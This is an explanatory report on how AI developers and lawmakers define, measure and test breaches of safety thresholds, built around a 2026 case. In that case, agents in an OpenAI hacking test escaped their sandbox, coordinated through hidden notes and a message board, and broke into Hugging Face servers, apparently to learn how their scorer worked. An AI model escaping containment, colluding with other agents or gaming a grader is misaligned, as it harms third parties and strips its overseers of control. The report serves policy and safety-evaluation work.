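# How AI developers define and count breaches of safety thresholds

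## What counts as a safety threshold and what counts as breaching it

A safety threshold is a limit that an AI developer or lawmaker sets in advance, and someone has to act once a model or company crosses it. The threshold may be defined by a level of dangerous ability, a rate of unwanted behaviour or a type of incident. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, and since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to follow their own frameworks. The frameworks and the law work only if people can recognise a breach, which proved difficult in July 2026 after an incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

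### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, able to run commands and take long series of steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI placed each agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of the incident, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

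The sandbox had one weak point, a service named Artifactory that supplied the agents with software packages. On July 8, agents exploited a flaw in it and reached the public internet. They also left notes for one another in Artifactory's folder names. On July 10, an agent found 14 exposed user credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next three days, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

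OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes earlier signs, tracing the first message between agents to May 12. Later that month, an internal team noticed the messages and some disallowed internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders linked the alert to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.

The best figures on scale come from outside OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at the company's premises for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the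 attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out the answers by a shortcut but believed that the automated scorer would check their method, which OpenAI's version did not do. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

These counts are estimates because the investigators focused on July 7 to 13, lacked data on a small part of the activity, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

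The incident raises four questions, and a threshold ought to let people answer each of them.

In its first disclosure, OpenAI promised to take its review to its safety committees under its own framework. One expert told Fortune (2026) that, on a plain reading of the framework, the models had reached "Critical", its top level. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

The attack on Hugging Face can be counted as one incident, 41 server processes, about 700 agents, or more than 17,000 automated actions. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the last figure, which Hugging Face reported. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 and called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The unit chosen could affect the penalty,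 because the suit seeks $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). At that rate, one incident would cost OpenAI $2,500, 80 incidents $200,000, 700 agents $1.75 million and 17,000 actions $42.5 million. A court could well choose another unit, since the complaint rests on public nuisance and on safety promises that Bonta calls deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

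In this test, OpenAI had asked the models to hack, but only inside the sandbox, and had removed protections that customers' versions carry. When OpenAI later reran the situation with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product, it found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The July behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how often customers would see anything like it, but the agents did break into real servers that belonged to somebody else.

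A California official told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" that would require OpenAI to report it under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

### Safety frameworks and their if-then structure

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks it measures, where it sets thresholds, and what it must do when a model reaches one. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first ones in late 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that nine of the twelve documents contained capability thresholds. The risks that recur across the frameworks are help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

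The documents require a developer to have certain protections in place before going further with a model that can do a certain dangerous thing. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) identifies two thresholds in sequence behind this rule.

A model reaches the enabling capability threshold when, with no added safeguards, it has an ability that could make extreme harm possible. In Meta's framework, one example is PhD-level proficiency in biology where a weapons scenario depends on it. Reaching the threshold marks a period of higher risk, in which the developer examines the model more closely and may need stronger protections, but harm won't necessarily follow.

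The acceptable deployment threshold applies only then. It concerns whether the risk that remains with the safeguards in place is low enough to release the model or continue training it. That depends on the model's abilities, how well the safeguards work, and who will get access. A model can therefore exceed the enabling capability threshold for years without breaking the rules.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level in a risk area until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

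The forum gives mostly practical reasons for this design. Nobody yet knows when a given ability will arrive, so a developer that built every protection at once would spend heavily on dangers that may be years off, while one that waited for harm would act too late. Setting a trigger in advance lets developers base this spending on evidence. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December on a proposal from OpenAI's leaders that follows the same logic. Developers would adopt common capability limits, and each would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed one. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this.

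The acceptable deployment threshold can move. A developer may judge risk against a fixed point in the past, or it may consider only how much risk its own model adds to what is already available. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold constant, but a careful company may fall behind less careful rivals. With a moving baseline, many small additions can add up to a large rise in risk even though no single release looks excessive, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguard requirements if a competitor has released a comparable system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, confirms that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor. A release that would have been a breach could therefore become permissible a few months later. Developers also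 rewrite their frameworks, so anyone who alleges a breach has to say which version applied. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Four things that a developer can breach

People use "threshold" for several kinds of line, and the evidence needed to show a breach differs for each.

A **capability threshold** describes what a model can do. Under OpenAI's definition, for example, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and develop working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that defenders don't yet know about) of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. Capability thresholds became the most common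 type because they are a compromise between two alternatives. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares them with limits on computing power, which are easy to measure but only loosely tied to danger, and with limits on the probability of harm, which aviation regulators can set from long accident records but AI developers can't. The same brief describes how to determine when a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

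A **behaviour limit** caps how often a model does something unwanted. For example, a developer might promise that its released model will answer no more than 2% of restricted questions, such as requests for help with a weapon. This doesn't measure the model's ability, because a model may know how to make a nerve agent and still refuse to explain it. Most frameworks avoid numbers, but METR singles out the frameworks of xAI and the coding company Magic for their heavy use of quantitative benchmarks. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities and may add "propensities", meaning what a model tends to do, which allows them to include behaviour limits.

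A **legal incident definition** concerns events in the world. SB 53 requires developers to notify the state of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. KQED summarises these as incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and Mission Local also lists dangerously deceptive model behaviour outside an evaluation. An alarming event may not meet this definition. If an event does meet it, the developer must report it, and breaches that duty only if it fails to do so by the deadline.

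A **procedural promise** concerns what the developer's own staff do. After the July incident, OpenAI introduced automated alerts for dangerous behaviour by its models. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If an alert arrives at 14:00 and staff let the run continue past 14:30 without having shown that the alert was false, they have broken the rule, even if it later proves to be a false alarm. The June 27 alert pointed to real activity and the run went on, but staff did not break this rule because OpenAI had not yet introduced it.

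Procedural promises are the easiest of the four to check for anyone with access to the records, because the evidence is a timestamp or a signature. OpenAI now relies on them more than it used to. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a required safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. A completed review shows that the company followed its procedure, but the reviewers may still have been wrong.

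### Exceedance, crossing and breach

This report uses three terms to distinguish events that news coverage tends to conflate. An *exceedance* is a single measurement or event above a stated limit, whether or not it breaks a rule. A *crossing* is a finding that a model has reached a capability threshold. A developer is in *breach* while it is violating its own rules or the law.

The table uses an invented developer as an example. Under its framework, the developer may not release a model at the High level until a safety group has approved the safeguards, and its models may answer no more than 2% of restricted questions.

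| What happens | Exceedance? | Crossing? | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a test before release, the model scores above the developer's warning level | Yes | Not yet | No |
| The safety group studies the evidence and concludes that the model has reached High | No new one | Yes | No |
| The developer keeps the model in-house for six weeks and builds safeguards | No | Already made | No |
| A manager releases the model before the safety group has approved the safeguards | No | Already made | Yes, until the group approves them or the developer withdraws the model |
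| After release, the model answers 3 of 100 restricted questions in a test | Yes, 3% against 2% | No | It depends on whether the cap applies to each test or to the model's true rate |

The crossing in the second row is lawful, and the developer wrote its framework expecting it. The EU code even requires at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached, which makes sense only if its drafters expect later models to reach higher tiers. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* disclosed such a crossing, designating a new model, Astra, as the company's first at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The finding required OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards, and the company would have been in breach only if it had continued without them. The release in the fourth row, by contrast, violates the developer's own rules and, if the company is large enough for SB 53 to apply, probably state law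 too, because the statute requires such a developer to "comply with" its framework.

A developer can also commit a breach without crossing a threshold. If it skips a test that its framework requires, it is in breach from the day the test was due, even though it will record no exceedance and make no finding. Counting only crossings would make that developer look like one of the safest.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was at High. OpenAI's rule for High models restricts deployment, and an internal test is not deployment, but the framework also asks for appropriate security controls while such a model is under development. If the research model was also at High, the case for a breach of the framework depends on whether a sandbox with that weak point counted as appropriate. If it had reached Critical, OpenAI needed sufficient safeguards throughout development, and without them the breach began before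 any agent touched Hugging Face's servers.

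## How a threshold must be written so that a breach can be recognised

A threshold should be written so that two people with the same evidence would agree on whether a model has reached it. Nobody could settle from the wording of OpenAI's "Critical" level whether the models in the Hugging Face incident had reached it.

### The parts of a threshold

An outsider who wants to check a promise such as the 2% cap on answers to restricted questions needs eight pieces of information:

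- The quantity measured. The developer has to define both a restricted question and an answer, since a model may refuse at first and then supply half of the recipe.
- The model version. The limit may cover only the model that customers use, or also the versions that staff use internally.
- Whether safeguards are on or off. If a model answers 20% of the questions and a filter blocks nine in ten of those answers, the rate with the filter on is 2%.
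- The level of elicitation. Testers may ask plainly, or they may use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.
- The statistic. The 2% could refer to the result of one test, the average of several, or the highest true rate that the results still allow.
- The limit itself, including whether a result of exactly 2% passes.
- The period. The developer may test once before release or every month.
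- The person who decides whether the evidence shows that the model is over the limit.

In 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its first year under a safety framework and found several lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its page of policy updates. One round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline, although the company considered its definition of the interval ambiguous. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The policy also mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin for growth in the models, but Anthropic could not confidently predict such a buffer with its methods. The delay could be checked from the dates, but nobody could have shown whether Anthropic had kept to the buffer, even though the policy gave a number for it.

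Other developers' thresholds have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. The frameworks were also unclear about who would make the final decision on major steps such as pausing development. The scores involve judgement and measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do.

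### xAI's numerical limits

xAI, which develops the Grok models, chose numbers. In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) gave a placeholder limit of "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a test of practical virology, next to an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists. Later that year it settled on two behaviour limits, which xAI (2025) repeated in a framework dated December 30. To qualify for deployment, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal set on biology and chemistry, which xAI had developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's replies to neutral questions with its replies under pressure to lie.

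xAI's 1-in-20 limit states clearly what is measured and the maximum allowed, but it leaves out the test conditions and schedule. A post on the AI Lab Watch blog, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, points out that xAI did not specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. Suppose a model answers 4 of 200 restricted questions when asked plainly and 30 of 200 when testers use jailbreaks. Its rate is 2% in the plain test, well under the 5% limit, and 15% in the jailbreak test, three times the limit. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the question set is internal. xAI also spoke of "maintaining" the rate, which suggests a continuing duty, but set no interval for new tests.

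When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, it wrote that the MASK results did not pose serious concerns because few people would use the model as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that xAI had stated its MASK limit without any exception for a model's purpose. An exception for coding models may well be reasonable, but a developer that wants one should write it into the threshold before seeing the results.

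Neither limit appears in the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the company assessed a new model under the December version as late as April. The June framework refers to risk tiers without listing them. xAI's final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were.

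This change makes it much harder for an outsider to demonstrate a breach. If a Grok model had answered 12 of 200 restricted questions (6%) in January, it would have exceeded the threshold, and xAI would have had to explain why it released the model anyway. Under the approach in place since June 30, the same result is one piece of evidence among several, and xAI can release the model if it judges the overall risk acceptable. The new approach does let xAI consider more evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model.

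### Anthropic's twofold acceleration

AI's ability to automate research is much harder to measure than refusals, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, sets a partly numerical threshold for it. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automated research.

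Dramatic acceleration means that overall AI capabilities advance at twice the baseline rate, so that one year brings two years' worth of progress. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined yearly gain of 9×. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81×, so a year at double the rate brings a gain of about 81×. Because the gains multiply, rates have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. Doubling the yearly gain to 18× therefore raises the rate to only log 18 / log 9, or about 1.3 times the baseline.

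An earlier version of the policy, from February 2026, described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. If AI tools let every researcher prepare twice as many experiments but the company has no extra computing power to run them, capabilities may improve only slightly faster. An assessor who measured productivity would then have reported that the threshold had been crossed, while one who measured the rate of progress would not. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities.

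Two assessors could still disagree about the current version, which specifies no index for measuring overall capabilities. They would have to compare the observed rate of progress with the rate they would have expected without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate seen over at least three model generations without such help. As AI does more of the research, the expected rate becomes harder to estimate. The policy sets no minimum duration for the doubling. Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been reached. It may count acceleration it expects but has not yet observed, and it need only consider it "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the acceleration. In February, Anthropic conceded that ruling out that an earlier version of its research threshold had been reached required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

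Crossing a threshold would also bind Anthropic less than a reader might assume, because the policy lists the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations if other developers do not, so an outsider who alleges a breach has to point to one of the company's own commitments.

### Verbal thresholds and the EU's measurable tiers

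Most capability thresholds contain no number. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's "CBRN uplift level 1" threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As METR quoted it in December 2025, a model reaches it if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons covers AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

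The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that its members all described a model's help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that each developer had to judge what this meant. If 10% of novices in a study completed a laboratory procedure with the internet alone and 20% completed it with a model, one assessor might call the help significant because the success rate doubled, while another might point out that four in five people still failed.

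The table compares the wording of four thresholds against the eight parts. When a threshold's wording omits a part, some frameworks cover it elsewhere. For example, METR credits seven developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not xAI, with provisions on elicitation.

| Part | xAI: restricted questions (December 2025) | OpenAI: High, biological and chemical | Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift level 1 | Anthropic: twofold acceleration |
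|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of questions answered | Help to novices beyond 2021 tools | Added expected harm | Rate of AI progress |
| Model version | Deployed system | Not stated | Not stated | Not tied to one model |
| Safeguards | Presumably on | Not stated | Off | Not relevant |
| Elicitation | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not relevant |
| Statistic | Share in an internal test | None | Expected harm, with no method | One year against two baseline years |
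| Limit | Below 1 in 20 | "Meaningful" | "Severe scale" | 2× |
| Period | Continuing, with no test interval | None | None | No minimum duration |
| Who decides | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic |

Verbal thresholds can be more exact than these. Anthropic's threshold for new types of chemical and biological weapons is crossed if a well-resourced team could use a model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes explain that the team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top programmes, that a "small number" means hundreds or so, and that the harm must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These definitions mean assessors don't have to guess what the threshold covers, though they still have to judge whether the model can replace the specialist.

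The EU's Code of Practice nominally goes further by requiring measurable risk tiers. Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires signatories to justify how the tiers keep risk acceptable, but it does not define "measurable". Elsewhere, the chapter allows developers to estimate risk as a qualitative score such as "moderate" or "critical", so a signatory could argue that a verbal tier qualifies if experts can consistently sort models into it. Google DeepMind's "severe scale" would be measurable in that sense only if it had a method for estimating expected harm.

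Signatories must also keep a safety margin that allows for improvements after testing, weak elicitation and failing safeguards. Before release, they must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risks, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If a developer describes these conditions carefully, the regulator has something close to a list of what would count as a breach, even if the developer's tiers are vague.

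### The dispute over "Critical"

Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. It can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention (the exploit route), or it can develop new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal (the strategy route).

Four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* how critics read this definition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it "looks awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, gave reasons: the agents had worked independently over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face and chained several zero-day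 exploits together.

The term "zero-day exploits" is easy to apply here, since the agents used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their sandbox. The phrase "of all severity levels" is harder to apply, as Johnson himself noted. It could mean that a model must produce exploits at every level, including the most serious. His example was a flaw that grants kernel-level access, meaning deep control over a computer's operating system, and it was unclear whether the July exploits went that far. The phrase could also mean only that the model isn't limited to minor flaws, in which case one serious exploit would be strong evidence of a breach. An early commentary on the framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described the Critical threshold as sounding "extremely high", which fits the stricter reading.

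The critics' case on this route is weakest on the requirement for "many" well-protected critical systems. After getting past OpenAI's own barriers, the agents broke into one other company, Hugging Face. An assessor could count the 41 server processes there as 41 systems or as one. It is also debatable how well protected Hugging Face was, since the agents had found exposed credentials, and whether a site that hosts AI models is a critical system.

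The critics have a stronger case on the phrase "without human intervention". OpenAI had set a hacking task and disabled safeguards, but no person guided the agents towards Hugging Face. If setting a task counted as intervention, no test could show that a model had reached the threshold.

The strategy route does not require any particular severity, so Johnson's doubt does not affect it. The agents chose to attack Hugging Face without being told to, so they had less guidance than a high-level goal would have given them. Whether the attack was new is debatable. Intruders have long used exposed credentials, but there was little precedent for hundreds of AI agents coordinating an attack through a message board. The definition describes what a model can do, and about 700 agents took part, so an assessor also has to decide whether a large group of copies counts as one model.

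On the July evidence, the critics have a plausible case under the strategy route, but the exploit route remains unproven. OpenAI's spokesperson addressed neither point and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI had faced a similar argument in February over whether the words "in conjunction with" excused it from adding safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex.

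In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treated the Hugging Face incident and the possible Critical status of its next model, Astra, as separate developments. In September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model, which implied that the July models had not met the Critical threshold. Outsiders cannot tell from that designation which phrase of the definition OpenAI thought those models did not meet.

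### Numbers, expert judgement and risk

Numerical limits make this kind of dispute less likely. Stelling and colleagues argue that a stated tolerance also gives outsiders a reference point for noticing when a company weakens its standards. Anyone could see that xAI's 1-in-20 limit had disappeared in June. If xAI had used the word "significant" and quietly begun to read it more generously, outsiders would have had much more trouble noticing. A number that the company fixes before testing also gives managers who want to release a finished model less room to reinterpret the limit.

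An exact number can still be a poor measure of danger. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls both of xAI's limits "near-meaningless". Under the MASK limit, a model that gave dishonest answers in 49 of 100 cases would have passed. A developer can also train a model to do well on a particular test without making it safer. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence on biological risks, since a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft defends its verbal thresholds by saying they offer flexibility while the understanding of AI risks is still developing.

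Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider a third option, stating how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might, for example, cap how far an AI system may raise the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Other industries already use such limits. US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's yearly risk of death from any one plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

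A risk threshold can help to set a capability threshold. In an invented example, a regulator decides that a model may add at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack. Analysts estimate that 50 untrained people a year would seriously attempt one with the model's help. Without safeguards, the model may raise each person's chance of success by at most 0.0001 / 50, or 1 in 500,000. If safeguards stop 99% of these people from getting help, the limit for each of the others rises to 1 in 5,000. If 500 people would try instead of 50, both limits become ten times stricter.

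The example also shows why developers can't rely on risk thresholds alone. Nobody knows reliably how many would-be attackers there are, and a trial with a few hundred volunteers could not detect an increase of 1 in 5,000. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk estimates for AI are highly unreliable, that companies would have an incentive to produce low ones, and that somebody has to weigh potential harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards. But they argue that a risk threshold connects a company's decisions to what society is willing to accept, and makes it harder to decide after a test that the result is tolerable. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

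A developer can offset the disadvantages of numbers and words by using both in a threshold. The verbal definition identifies the danger, and the numerical rule determines when the developer must act. Experts may still be allowed to declare a crossing on other evidence before the model reaches the number, but they should not be able to cancel a crossing after the model has reached it.

### Rewriting the Critical threshold

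The table shows one way to rewrite the exploit route in OpenAI's definition. Its numbers are illustrative, and a regulator might choose others.

| Part of the definition | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|
| A model | One model version with safeguards off; up to 100 copies may work together |
| Can find and develop working zero-day exploits | It produces an exploit for a flaw unknown to the system's maker, using at most $20,000 of computing power per system, and outside testers reproduce the exploit |
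| "Of all severity levels" | At least one flaw scores 9.0 or more on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scale that runs to 10 |
| In many well-protected critical systems | It succeeds against at least 5 of 20 systems, which an outside body draws at random from a list of 200 used in power, banking, health care and telecommunications, all fully updated and with standard security settings |
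| Without human intervention | Nobody gives the model any input after the first instruction |

The rule also needs to say when the test is run and who signs the result. The developer runs the test before its staff start using a new model, and every three months after that. It also runs the test within 14 days of learning that its models have broken into somebody else's systems. A named executive signs the result within two working days. The model crosses the threshold if it succeeds five times, including once on a severe flaw.

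Two assessors who applied this rule to the July incident would agree on the outcome. The break-in would not count as a crossing, because the agents had not attacked 20 systems drawn from the list, but it would require a test. OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion on July 20, so it would have had until August 3 to finish the test. If it still had no result on August 4, it would have been in breach, whether or not the models were capable enough to cross the threshold.

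The rule has drawbacks. Testers would have to report every new flaw to the system's maker and help get it fixed, and the outside body would have to keep the list up to date. The choice of five systems is partly arbitrary, and a model that broke into four power-grid controllers would be alarming enough for experts to declare a crossing early. A result of four also leaves some doubt about the model's ability, because it might have broken into a fifth system with a few more attempts.

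## How many test runs it takes to show that a limit is met or exceeded

Developers have to check even a carefully written limit with a finite number of test runs, so chance affects the result. The invented developer's limit allows its models to answer no more than 2% of restricted questions, and its model answered 3 of 100 in a test. A model with a true rate of exactly 2% would answer three or more in about a third of such tests, so the result is weak evidence that the model exceeds the limit. Before testing, a developer can work out how many runs it needs and which results would show that the limit is met or exceeded.

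### From yes-or-no outcomes to a count

Graders must record each run as a failure, meaning the model did the unwanted thing, or as a clean run. They classify partial answers by a rule they set beforehand. The tester counts k failures in n runs and uses that count to estimate the true rate p, the share of failures in an unlimited number of runs.

Suppose that every run has the same probability p of failure and that no run affects another. One particular sequence with k failures and n − k clean runs then has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Several sequences give the same count. With three runs and one failure, for example, the failure can come first, second or third. In general there are C(n, k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) such sequences, so

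P(k failures in n runs) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Statisticians call this the binomial distribution. The formula still works when some questions are more likely than others to get an answer, as long as the tester draws each question at random from a large pool and asks it once. The rate p is then the average over the pool. Runs that repeat the same prompt are not independent in this sense, and counting them as if they were makes a test look bigger than it is.

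### Tests without a failure

With no failures, the formula simplifies to (1 − p)^n. A model that fails 5% of the time has a 0.95^10, or 60%, chance of passing ten runs in a row, so ten passes are weak evidence that a model's failure rate is below a limit of 1 in 20.

The upper confidence bound is the highest true rate still compatible with the results. At 95% confidence, the tester looks for the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

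(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, Zhu and Chang (2026) used the exact bound to check whether their procedure for finding faults in a simulated system would wrongly flag healthy components. It flagged none of 20, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the rate of wrong flags (the rule of three gives 15%). The procedure passed because this bound was below the 20% limit they had set in advance. Against a limit of 10%, the same result would have been inconclusive.

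For a limit of 1 in 20, such as xAI's former cap on answers to restricted questions, 59 clean runs support the claim "under 1 in 20" at 95% confidence. That confidence level requires 0.95^n, the chance of n clean runs if the true rate were 1 in 20, to be at most 5%. It is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59.

At 95% confidence, a model at or above the limit passes the test at most 5% of the time. A model that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being under the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely the model was to be under the limit before the test.

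A 59-run test is short, but it often fails models that are well within the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 1%, a fifth of the 5% limit, has only a 55% chance of producing 59 clean runs. A tester can allow one failure by planning 93 runs, or two by planning 124, but has to choose the number before testing starts. If a tester starts with 59 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 93, a model with a true rate of exactly 5% passes 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

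### What 200 runs can settle

If a model's true failure rate is exactly at a limit of 5%, a tester would expect 10 failures in 200 runs. The chance of 4 or fewer is 2.6% and the chance of 5 or fewer is 6.2%, so the tester can rule out a rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence only if there are at most 4 failures. The chance of 16 or more is 4.4% and the chance of 15 or more is 7.8%, so it takes at least 16 failures to show that the model is over the limit. These are one-sided exact (Clopper-Pearson) bounds, each with its own 5% risk of error.

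| Failures in 200 runs | What the exact bounds show | Verdict from the bare percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | The limit is met | Pass |
| 5 to 9 | Nothing settled | Pass |
| 10 to 15 | Nothing settled | Fail |
| 16 or more | The limit is exceeded | Fail |

A developer that looks only at the percentage would pass a model with 9 failures in 200, because 4.5% is under 5%. Yet 9 failures are compatible with a true rate as high as 7.7%, and a model whose true rate is exactly 5% would pass 45% of the time. Looking only at the percentage can also be unfair to the developer. In the earlier example, 12 answers in 200 would have put a Grok model above xAI's limit. That is 6%, but it doesn't show that the model's true rate was above 5%. Whether 12 answers exceed the limit depends on which statistic the limit's wording specifies.

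The larger test is also much kinder to good models, as the chances of passing show.

| True failure rate | 59 runs, no failures allowed | 200 runs, up to 4 failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 55% | 95% |
| 2% | 30% | 63% |
| 3% | 17% | 28% |
| 5% (at the limit) | 4.8% | 2.6% |

The test is less reliable at detecting models that exceed the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 8% would reach 16 failures in only 54% of tests, and nearly all the other tests would be inconclusive.

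More runs narrow the range of observed failure rates that leave the question unsettled. To show that a model fails less than 5% of the time, a tester can accept up to 38 failures in 1,000 runs (3.8%), but only 4 in 200 (2%). The number of runs needed rises steeply as the model's true failure rate approaches the limit. A developer whose model fails 1% of the time needs 181 runs for a 95% chance of showing that it is under 5%. If the model fails 4% of the time, the developer needs roughly 4,600 runs, and improving the model may take less effort than running them.

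### How much evidence a release decision needs

A 95% bound carries the same risk of error whether the failure is a rude reply or instructions for a nerve agent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead bases the amount of testing on how serious a mistake would be. The method compares the hypothesis that a model causes harm at an unacceptable rate p with the hypothesis that it does so at a lower, acceptable rate r × p. In Kaur's main example r is 0.5, so an acceptable model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one.

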